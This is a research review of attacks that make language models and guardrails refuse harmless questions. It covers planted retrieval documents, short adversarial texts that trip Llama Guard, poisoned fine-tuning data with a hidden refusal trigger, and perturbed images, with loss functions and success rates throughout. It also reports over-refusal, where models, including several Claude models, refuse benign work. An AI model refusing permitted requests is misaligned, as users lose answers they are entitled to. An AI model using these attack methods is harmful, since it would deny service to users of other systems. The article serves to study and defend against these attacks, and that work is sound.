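# Attacks that turn a language model's safety refusals against its users, and how they transfer to proprietary systems

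## Refusals, retrieval and the attacks that exploit them

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn such models into assistants that answer questions, and train them to decline some requests, such as one for instructions on making a weapon. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to answer, or claims to be unable to, and gives the user nothing of substance.

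Security researchers have found that outsiders can make a language model refuse harmless questions. The attacker plants text where the model will read it alongside the user's question, such as in a web page or customer review, and the model then withholds an answer it would otherwise have given. The attacker needs no password and, in most versions of the attack, doesn't change the model itself. Researchers call this jamming, denial of service or a blocking attack, among other names.

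### How a model comes to refuse

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's development, teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of internet text. Developers then fine-tune the model, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. People write examples of good responses for the model to imitate. Other people compare responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model toward responses that score well on that prediction. If the examples and preferences favour declining dangerous requests, the model learns to decline them, which is called safety alignment. Because the model learns this tendency from examples, it has to extrapolate when a new request resembles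 the refused ones in some ways and differs in others.

Many operators add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. The simplest guardrails match forbidden words. Others are themselves language models. Llama Guard, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned to label a conversation safe or unsafe and to name the category of violation. NIST describes such filters as a supplementary layer of defence. It warns that attackers can fool them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

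Either safeguard can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Jailbreaks, the best-known attacks on language models, exploit false negatives by wording a harmful request so that the model complies. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether attackers could also exploit false positives. They treat the safeguard as a function *f* that returns 1 for a request it classifies as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts from requests for which *f* returns 0 and looks for a small addition that makes it return 1, whatever the user has asked. False positives also occur without an attacker, which researchers call over-refusal, but blocking attacks trigger them on purpose.

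A jailbreaker is normally the user of the system and writes most of the model's input. In a blocking attack, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who may control only a small part of the input.

### How a retrieval system answers a question

Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a model uses them to answer it. Companies use RAG to give a model recent or private information that its training did not cover. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes the standard design. For example, a traveller might ask a review site's assistant whether a certain hotel is quiet at night.

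Before any question arrives, the system runs every review through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector the same way and measures its similarity to each review's vector, often by the cosine of the angle between the two. It keeps the *k* most similar reviews, a method called top-*k* retrieval. The experiments usually use *k* = 5. The system then puts the five reviews and the question into a prompt template, with an instruction such as "Answer from the reviews, and reply 'I don't know' if they contain no answer." The model generates its reply from the whole prompt.

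By the last step, everything has become one stretch of text. NIST traces many of the security problems of these applications to the fact that instructions and data do not reach the model through separate channels, so the model must distinguish them by their wording. Someone who can add a sentence to a review can therefore add it to the prompt. If the sentence is a hidden command, the technique is called prompt injection. A document can also contain no command and instead make the question look like one the model should not answer.

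Outsiders can put such a document in many places. Some systems search the web, where anybody can publish a page, and others index wikis, forums, social media or customer feedback, and nobody checks all of this material. Shafran and colleagues used two collections, one with over 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other with over 8.8 million web documents. An attacker can also target something other than the documents. Zhang, Xiong and Mao consider one attacker who alters the prompt template stored on a user's computer, either through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious template, and another who adds poisoned examples to the data a company uses to fine-tune its model.

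A planted document has to do two things, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write as a joint condition. Let *q* be the question, *K* the original collection, *d* the planted document, *R* the retriever and *G* the model that writes the answer. The attack works if

$$d \in R(q,\; K \cup \{d\};\; k) \quad \text{and} \quad G(q, D) \in Y_{\text{refusal}}$$

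where *D* is the set of retrieved documents, *d* among them, and *Y* is the set of refusals. The first half requires the document to rank among the top *k*. The second requires it to prevail over the other documents in the prompt, some of which may well contain the answer. The first half can be easy. One older attack that the paper re-ran against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got its documents retrieved for 94% of the questions in one dataset and blocked only 5.6% of them.

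### Blocking compared with false answers and with exhausted hardware

NIST sorts attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks, which include blocking, keep people from using the system. Integrity attacks make the system produce what the attacker wants. Privacy attacks extract information, and a fourth category, misuse, includes jailbreaks.

The closest relative of a blocking attack is PoisonedRAG, an attack on integrity that several of these papers use for comparison. It plants documents that lead a retrieval system to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Both attacks enter the system by the same route and share much of their technique. As Shafran and colleagues point out, an attacker could turn PoisonedRAG into a blocking attack by choosing a refusal as the "wrong answer". PoisonedRAG leaves users believing something false, whereas a blocking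 attack leaves them without an answer, and they may look elsewhere.

The phrase "denial of service" causes more confusion, because researchers also use it for attacks that overload the hardware. An attacker can slow a service down by sending requests that produce extremely long outputs, which take up processor time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Crabs*, report raising response latency more than 250-fold in this way, without access to the model's internals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalSloth*, found that ordinary-sounding instructions for impractical and pointless tasks were enough. These attacks harm the provider and everyone who shares its machines. A blocking attack uses very little of the provider's computing power, since a refusal is usually short, and it affects only the people who ask the targeted question. In their tests, Shafran and colleagues found no case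 where their planted documents came up for any other question.

NIST's taxonomy lists three ways to disrupt availability through planted prompts: setting the model a time-consuming task, forbidding it to use certain tools, and corrupting the format of its output. All three rely on the model following an instruction rather than on its safety training, which the newer blocking attacks exploit.

### Why an attacker would want silence

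An attacker can gain as much by suppressing an answer as by changing it. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Someone with a criminal record may want no answer to questions that would bring up the court reports, and a bad employee may want none to questions about customer complaints. They also mention legal document review and regulatory compliance, where a system that fails to answer one question could leave an inconvenient fact undiscovered. In each case the attacker cannot delete the damaging documents, and often cannot see them, but can add a new document.

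The paper also argues that a refusal is stealthier than a false answer, because it makes no claim that a reader could check against another source. Refusals are also common enough in normal use that a user has little reason to suspect sabotage. In the paper's tests, with no attack under way, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place because the question had tripped a filter for sexual content.

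Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, take nearly the opposite view. They call explicit refusals conspicuous and easy to detect, and they study attacks that produce vague answers instead. When a model under such an attack is asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", it discusses the song fluently and cites conflicts between sources (which the attacker has made up), but never commits to an answer. They argue that users will attribute the vagueness to gaps in the documents.

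The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because one compares refusals with false answers and the other compares them with vague ones. The comparisons also involve different observers. An operator who logs responses can search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and notice a sudden rise, which makes refusals easier to monitor, but a single user sees one refusal and has nothing to compare it with. Both arguments rest on how people would probably react, so the stealth ranking of refusals, false answers and vague answers is only plausible.

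### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of questions a system answered before the attack that it no longer answers afterward. This includes questions it originally answered incorrectly. Shafran and colleagues exclude questions the system failed to answer before the attack because they see no reason for anyone to block them.

Suppose a tester asks a system 200 questions and it answers 160 of them. The tester then adds the blocking documents and asks again, and the system now fails to answer 120 of those 160. The attack success rate is 120/160, or 75%. Counting all the unanswered questions, including the 40 that failed from the start, would give (120 + 40)/200, or 80%, which would credit the attack with failures it did not cause.

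The difference can be larger in practice. Li and colleagues built an attack that they call TabooRAG and tested it on GPT-5.2 with 200 questions from each of three public datasets. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of general factual questions, the success rate was 76.3% with the already-failing questions filtered out and 87.0% with them left in. On MS-MARCO, which consists of web searches, the figures were 68.5% and 76.5%, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 94.5% and 98.5%. ("Filtered" refers here only to the choice of questions. The paper separately reports success rates after a security filter has screened the planted documents.)

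Those pairs of numbers also indicate how often the system failed without an attack. If the questions that failed before the attack also failed during it, the NQ figures imply that GPT-5.2 had answered only about 55% of the questions before the attack, and the HotpotQA figures imply less than a third. Much of this is probably due to the instruction to reply "I don't know" whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer. Because the system answered so few questions before the attack, the 94.5%, the most striking of the three results, is based on perhaps 60 questions.

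It can be hard to decide whether a response counts as an answer. Shafran and colleagues first compared the embeddings of blocked responses with that of a standard refusal, and found that they were often not similar. When asked how many seasons a television series had, one model replied at length that its documents did not give the number. This was clearly a refusal, but its similarity to the refusal the attackers were aiming for was only 0.34, where 1 means identical, while its similarity to the original, genuine answer was 0.78. Shafran and colleagues and later researchers therefore use another language model to judge each response.

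Li and colleagues tested whether "I don't know" replies came from triggered safety training or honestly reported that the documents were no help. For 212 such replies, they removed the instruction that had prescribed the phrase and reran the questions with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model refused outright in 206 cases. This is good evidence that, at least for this attack, the planted document caused the refusal and the prompt template supplied the wording.

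A yes-or-no count is less suited to evasive answers. The judge in that study checks whether a response declines or says it can't answer, so a fluent paragraph that leaves the question open could pass as an answer. For their vaguer attacks, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues instead use a graded score of how far a response resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much of it is new information rather than padding. Success rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not interchangeable.

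### What the attacker can see and touch

An attack's success rate means little unless we know the attacker's capabilities. Every document-based attack requires the ability to add text to the collection, an ability NIST calls resource control. The literature's other assumptions about the attacker fall into three levels.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters, and can search efficiently by computing which replacement for each word of a candidate text would make a refusal more likely. Attackers can realistically have such access to models that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard. With this access, Zhang, Xiong and Mao produced texts of about 30 characters that caused Llama Guard 3 to reject over 97% of users' requests.

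Black-box access with repeated queries means that the attacker can question the target system and read its replies but cannot look inside. In the version that Shafran and colleagues assume, the attacker does not know which language model or embedding model the system uses, or how many documents it retrieves, but can edit the planted document repeatedly and see what changes. Li and colleagues found that this trial and error took an average of 3,913 model calls for a single question. An operator might well notice somebody asking the same question thousands of times while a document in the collection keeps changing.

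At the third level, which Li and colleagues assume, the attacker has no contact with the target before the attack. Their attacker builds a small imitation of a retrieval system around a surrogate model, one the attacker can access, and refines the document until the surrogate refuses. The attacker then plants the finished document. TabooRAG needs nine model calls per question on average, none of them to the target. The attack works only if it transfers, meaning that a document that blocks the surrogate also blocks a target it was not adjusted for.

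Papers use "black-box" for both of the last two levels, though Li and colleagues call theirs "strict", and the difference matters a good deal when comparing results. All the document attacks described so far also require the attacker to anticipate the question. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its exact wording, and defend this by pointing to standardised questionnaires and products with a fixed set of built-in queries. The assumption is less plausible for a free-form chat assistant.

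## Why harmless questions get refused when the surrounding text looks risky

Safety training teaches a model to answer some requests and decline others. Blocking attacks exploit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which arises near the boundary between the two groups. Most questions fall far from that boundary, but a few harmless ones, such as "How can I kill all Python processes?" (a routine question about stopping a program), fall close to it because they share words with dangerous requests.

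A model can also refuse a harmless question because of the text around it in the prompt, which can be retrieved documents, earlier conversation or the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt).

Models are also inconsistent about which prompts they refuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites to six commercial models, then collected four new replies to every prompt that a model had refused, excluding the openly harmful ones. Every model refused some prompts on one attempt but not on another, and the number of such prompts ranged from 9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusals also depended on the kind of request, not just its topic. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an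 explanation of the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them.

### Testing models with harmless questions

The early standard test for such refusals was XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" It soon became too easy for models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the 250.

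Cui and colleagues automated the writing of such prompts with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with fewer safety restrictions. The model wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that might still be refused. Cui and colleagues kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe. In a check against expert labels, this panel let through 16% of the toxic prompts. Because fewer than a tenth of the rewrites were toxic to begin with, they estimate that less than 2% of the finished set is toxic.

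The result was 80,000 harmless prompts. A harder subset contains about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. Another 600 prompts, which are toxic, are included to detect models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families. The table shows the share of the harder subset that some of these models refused.

| Family | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
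|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301) | 57.4% | GPT-4o (08-06) | 13.0% |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates overstate how often the models refuse in ordinary use, because earlier refusals determined which prompts entered the hard subset. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73% and the GPT-3.5 version 49%. The selection probably also makes models that came out too late to influence it look better than they should.

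Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues ranked the models by each refusal rate and found a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order in both. A later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was typical. It refused only 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but also only 62% of the toxic ones. Most developers had evidently made their models more or less cautious overall, and few had made them better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

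Later researchers used search programs to find harmless prompts that models refuse. *ORFuzz* (2025) describes a program that mutates prompts and keeps the ones that trigger refusals. Ten models refused its 1,855 test cases 63.56% of the time on average. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) evolved prompts against one model, and other models refused them too, so the search had found triggers that several models share.

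The problem now looks nearly solved on the older over-refusal suites. When Jordan ran them in August 2026, models answered almost everything. Methods for reducing over-refusal have also multiplied. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes one that adjusts word choice during generation, which cut such refusals by 10.35% on average.

At least some of Anthropic's models refuse harmless questions more often in specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on the tier labelled benign. That tier has only 12 prompts, each run five times, so the exact figure is unreliable, but such refusals are clearly not rare. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Fable 5 with three other models, which refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks. On MedQA,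 a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 got no credit for 258 questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. Wherever Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of questions, it ranked last of the four on raw accuracy but first on the questions it answered.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate environments in text and was not designed to study refusals. Even so, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of its items, while none of the other 16 models produced a refusal from its provider. In 99.4% of these refusals, the stated reason was that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. Such a uniform notice suggests a guardrail more than a refusal written by the model. The user gets no answer either way, but if a guardrail is responsible, an attacker would have to fool it instead of the model.

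### When the context causes the refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench consist mainly of single prompts, but in practice questions rarely come without surrounding text. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) addresses this limitation with multi-turn test conversations, and several experiments changed the surrounding text to test its effect.

An operator's own instructions can also have a large effect. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the toxic prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones. *RefusalBench* reports that under one of its four alternative framings, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing 0.6% of prompts to refusing 86.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed because it already refused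 nearly 100%. Those rates include prompts from outside the benign tier, so some of the added refusals may have been appropriate.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect refusals. Jordan took prompts from the public suites that a model refused only some of the time and placed before each one an unrelated request that the model would refuse. Compliance fell for every model with at least 20 such prompts. In *GlobeBench*, Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of items that reached back more than 40 turns into the history, compared with 40.7% of the others. The newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 showed little or no such difference.

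For blocking attacks, the most relevant context is a retrieved document. *COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "context-driven over-refusal" for refusals caused by the supplied material when the request itself is benign. For example, a model might refuse a historian's request to summarize a document about a massacre.

The researchers tested this with two collections of religious texts, the Islamic hadith and the Jewish Talmud. Scholars study both for legitimate reasons, and both mention warfare, punishment and personal conduct. A small model wrote questions about each text, and an embedding model fetched the closest passages. The researchers kept the cases in which Llama Guard 3 flagged at least one passage as unsafe. They then ran 13 models on eight tasks, including question answering, summarising and translation, under three system prompts of increasing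 strictness.

Refusal rates varied greatly by task. On average, models refused 12% of question-answering requests and far more requests for translation and several other tasks. Llama 3 refused no keyword-extraction requests without a system prompt, but refused all of them under the strictest one. GPT-4o mini refused 78% of hadith translations under that prompt. However, stricter instructions did not always increase refusals. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused almost 60% of the hadith translations without a system prompt and none with either system prompt.

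Two design choices raise these numbers. The researchers generated five replies per prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any one of them was a refusal, and they left models that hardly ever refused out of the averages. The results for a single retrieved passage rest on just 131 prompts. However, the researchers did not count a reply as a refusal if it only reported missing information, so the figures separate unwillingness to answer from lack of information better than the usual measure of blocking does.

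The low rate for question answering matters because blocking attacks on retrieval systems target that task. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on questions and answers, which would make the boundary clearer there than in translation. Ordinary sensitive text is therefore a fairly weak trigger in this setting, which matters most for these attacks, though it sometimes works.

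Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) controlled the context more tightly in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark, RAGREFUSE, has 2,970 samples across medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, finance, law and a catch-all domain. Each sample pairs a benign or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, in one of 15 arrangements of harmless and harmful text. For example, a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain might come with two ordinary medical passages and one about a fake certificate for euthanasia.

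Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the benign questions, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled its refusal rate. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern added roughly 20 to 25% more refusals. Chemistry questions drew the most refusals, followed by medical and legal ones, while cybersecurity questions were among the least affected.

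The experiment covers only two small models, and their results differ too much to give a typical figure for retrieval systems. Some of the 53.4% may not be safety refusals. The prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages, and where every passage was harmful, none may have contained the answer. If the model truthfully said so, its reply could have been counted as an "indirect refusal".

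In COVER, refusals generally fell as the number of passages rose from 1 to 20, whereas in RAGREFUSE they rose, probably because the extra passages had different content. RAGREFUSE kept the pattern of harmful and harmless passages fixed, so longer contexts held more harmful text, while COVER mostly added harmless passages around a risky one. Refusals in COVER also rose with the number of unsafe passages. Passage length may have contributed to COVER's overall decline too. To fit every model's limit, the researchers cut passages to about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) when there was one and about 166 when there were 20, so the risky passage got shorter as others were added. Under either explanation, an attacker who can plant only one document among many starts at a disadvantage.

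Context often changes whether a request is acceptable, so developers cannot solve the problem by having models ignore it. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that context had a large effect on people's judgements of safety. They also found notable mismatches between people's judgements and those of models, particularly commercial models in contexts that people considered safe.

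### The refusal direction

Researchers with access to a model's internals can see part of what happens when it refuses. As a model processes a prompt, it updates its activations, a vector for each token, layer by layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in these activations that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones.

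They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the positions just after the instruction, where the model has read all of it and is about to reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

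Here **x** is the activation for prompt *t* at position *i* and layer *l*. The calculation gives one candidate vector for each combination of position and layer. Arditi and colleagues used separate validation prompts to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal without otherwise disturbing the model. The direction of that vector is the refusal direction.

They intervened in two ways. The first was to add **r** to the activations at its layer while the model read a harmless instruction. The second was to remove from every activation whatever part of it lay along the direction:

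$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction were (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

Across 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones. With the vector added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is causal evidence that shifting a model's activations along one direction can be enough to produce a refusal, whatever the question. The activations just before the reply depend on the whole prompt, so text in a retrieved document could in principle cause the same shift. Confirming that it does would require measurements on actual blocking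 documents.

The formula compares harmful instructions with harmless ones. Models usually refuse the first and answer the second, so the comparison alone cannot separate recognising harm from declining to answer. Jordan cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a model could refuse a question without internally representing it as harmful, which would fit the yoga example. Jordan also cites evidence that rephrasing a question can change whether a model refuses it, even when the content stays the same.

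The surrounding text still mattered in one of the original experiments, in which Arditi and colleagues permanently edited Llama 2 7B so that it could no longer write to the refusal direction. The edited model complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen models showed almost no such difference. In Llama 2, then, either refusal does not depend entirely on that direction or the system prompt acts by another route.

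Maskey and colleagues computed a similar difference between retrieval prompts that a model answered and those it wrongly refused, and used the difference to reduce over-refusal. They caution that the two groups may be less clearly separated when an attacker has written the text.

### Are safer models easier to block?

If blocking attacks exploit a model's caution, the most cautious models should be the easiest to block. Shafran and colleagues do report that higher safety scores are correlated with higher vulnerability. They mainly compare vulnerability with scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that combines several measures, including how well a model avoids toxic language, protects private training data and withstands small changes in wording.

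Shafran and colleagues compared the DecodingTrust scores of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral with how easily each model could be blocked. They used only the 7-billion-parameter versions because DecodingTrust had tested compressed versions of the larger models. Llama 2, which DecodingTrust rated the most trustworthy overall and the least toxic, was the easiest to block. On Natural Questions, the researchers' optimised documents blocked 60 to 72% of the questions Llama 2 had answered, compared with 32 to 51% for Vicuna and Mistral, which they treat as about equally resistant. Mistral's DecodingTrust scores came from a different fine-tuned version than the one they attacked.

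The comparison uses rankings and includes no correlation coefficient, which would mean little with three models anyway. The finding amounts to the same model topping both lists, which would happen by chance one time in three. Even a perfect match between two orderings of three models would happen by chance one time in six.

Shafran and colleagues describe other safety benchmarks as uncorrelated with resistance to blocking, but the rankings they list mostly suggest that safer models are more vulnerable. SALAD-Bench ranks both sizes of Llama 2 as safest, followed by Llama 3, Mistral and both sizes of Vicuna. Their own order, from most to least vulnerable, is Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1, Vicuna 7B, Mistral and Vicuna 13B. If models that SALAD-Bench places together count as tied, and Llama 3 stands in for Llama 3.1, the rank correlation between safety and vulnerability is about 0.88. Another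 benchmark, ALERT, ranks the three 7B models for safety in exactly the order of their vulnerability. SafetyBench is evidence against the pattern, since some of its evaluations rate Llama 2 7B as less safe than both Vicuna models. Together, these rankings support the claim that safer models are more vulnerable somewhat better than the DecodingTrust comparison does, but they still cover only six small models, including two pairs that are different sizes of the same model.

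The results on over-refusal make the claim more believable. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, and Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% of their hard harmless prompts. But they measured refusals without an attacker, and a model can be easy to block for reasons unrelated to safety training. Llama 2 7B was also the easiest of the three models to block with documents designed to produce a plain "I don't know". In one configuration, these documents worked on 60% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 44% for each of the other two. A proper test would vary only the strength of one model's safety training and measure how often the same attack succeeds at each level.

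## Short prompts, images and false warnings that trigger refusals

An attacker can also exploit over-refusal without a retrieval system, by inserting risky-looking text into the user's prompt. Many programs keep their prompt template in a settings file and send it along with whatever the user types, so an attacker who edits that file can add a few words to every question the user asks. Attackers can also use images, or sounds that a robot's microphone picks up.

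### A short text that makes a safeguard reject everything

The attack on Llama Guard 3 by Zhang and colleagues goes through the template. They wanted a short insertion that would make a safeguard reject any harmless request, and they scored each candidate text *a* with a loss function, where lower is better:

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \text{CE}\big(f(m \oplus a),\, t\big) \;+\; w_1\,\text{length}(a)^2 \;+\; w_2\,\text{similarity}(a, a_0)$$

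Here *M* is a set of harmless requests, *m* ⊕ *a* is a request *m* with the text *a* added, and *t* is the rejection the attacker wants, such as Llama Guard's verdict "unsafe" or the start of a chatbot's apology. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model is likely to produce *t*. For a one-word verdict, it is about 0.1 if the model gives the rejection a 90% probability and 2.3 if it gives 10%. The second term penalises long texts. The third penalises texts close in meaning to *a*₀, the openly harmful request the search starts from. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much length and similarity count.

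The third term matters because a guardrail is arguably doing its job when it rejects a harmless question with an openly harmful request attached. Zhang and colleagues start with such a request, the most effective one in a public collection, and then make it shorter and harder to recognise. In each round, the search program proposes replacement words using the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each word would change the output. It also tries deleting words that carry little weight in the model's processing. It drops candidates that no longer block enough requests and continues with the lowest-scoring one that remains. The success rate is high from the start, so the search mostly disguises the text, which ends up looking like a few meaningless words.

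Zhang and colleagues tested the texts on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. When they added texts averaging 40 characters to the end of harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 rejected 98.8% of the requests. When they allowed only English words, the texts averaged 30 characters and the rejection rate was 97.4%. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the texts averaged 49 characters and the rate was 97.6%. The guardrail therefore doesn't need an obviously toxic word to reject a request, although words missing from the list may have had the same effect.

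When the attack text came at the end of a request, all three generations of Llama Guard blocked 96 to 99% of requests. When it was inserted at a random position, the original Llama Guard blocked 53.5%, the second version 79.6% and the third 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have neglected false positives. Another possible explanation is that a guardrail that gets better at spotting harmful text anywhere in a message also becomes easier to trigger from anywhere. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The end-position figures are more relevant because a template normally gives the attacker a fixed position. The attack also worked better on short requests than on long ones.

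An attacker without access to the model's internals has no gradients, so they replace, delete and rearrange words at random and count how many requests the safeguard then rejects. This version of the attack still blocked 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, and up to 52.7% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. It still depended partly on white-box access, because the replacement words came from a list that the white-box search had often picked.

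Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons, and that nonsensical text disturbs reasoning less. They did not test this, and it fits GPT-4o poorly because, unlike OpenAI's o1, that model has no separate reasoning stage before it answers. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o over-refuses less in general. Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused 57.4% and 13.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which is close to the 52.7% and 15.5% here. The versions and prompts may well have differed, so the match could be a coincidence. Running the same attack on a dozen models with known over-refusal rates would be an easy way to find out.

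### Training new refusals into a model

Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the model itself by poisoning its fine-tuning data. The attacker could be an insider or someone who publishes a dataset that others download. They supply malicious examples but leave the training process unchanged.

In the basic version of the attack, each training example pairs a harmless question with a refusal. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten such examples. Afterward, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests, and GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

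The other version installs a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The training data contained each question twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger sentence and a refusal. The trigger was a bland instruction that would not stand out in any prompt template. When it was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. These runs used 20 training examples instead of ten, but half the examples in a set of such pairs have normal answers, so the number of refusals may have been the same.

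Poisoned fine-tuning also makes a model refuse legitimate requests, but by a different mechanism. Inserted text exploits refusals the model learned in safety training, while poisoned examples teach it a new rule for refusing, which can apply even when nothing in the request looks dangerous. A model with no safety training could in principle learn that rule. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore evidence of how easily a small amount of data can change a model, but it is little evidence of how cautious the model was beforehand.

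A suspicious user can read the template in the settings file, but a backdoored model should behave normally in any test that leaves out the trigger. The company would therefore have to find the problem in its training data.

### Images that make a model refuse

When a model accepts images, an attacker can hide the cause of a refusal from the user. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MLLM-Refusal, which makes barely visible changes to ordinary pictures so that a model refuses harmless questions about them.

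The models they attacked have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a vector, a component called a projector converts that vector into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model answers the question. All the parts respond smoothly to small changes in the pixels, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate which changes make a refusal more likely. For a picture *x*, the search looks for the change *δ* that solves

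$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,|Q|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\;\sum_{q \in Q} p_M(R \mid x + \delta,\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where 𝓜 is the set of models under attack, *Q* is a set of practice questions and *p* is the probability that a model gives the refusal *R*. The condition on the right limits how far any pixel may change. Shao and colleagues set *ε* to 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could move by at most 8.

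The attacker uses practice questions in place of the question the user will ask. They may know that question exactly, know roughly what it will be about, or know nothing and practise on general questions such as "What is happening in the picture?" The researchers tested all three cases on four open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, using 100 picture-and-question pairs from each of four datasets. The average refusal rate was 93% with the exact question, 92% with similar questions and 88% with general ones. With unaltered pictures, LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the same questions on one of the datasets.

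Changed pictures prepared with general practice questions also made the models refuse 86% of unrelated questions on average. Because the picture stays in the model's context, the model could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation after a user uploads one. Preparing a picture took about 10 minutes on a graphics processor when the attacker knew the question and about 46 minutes otherwise.

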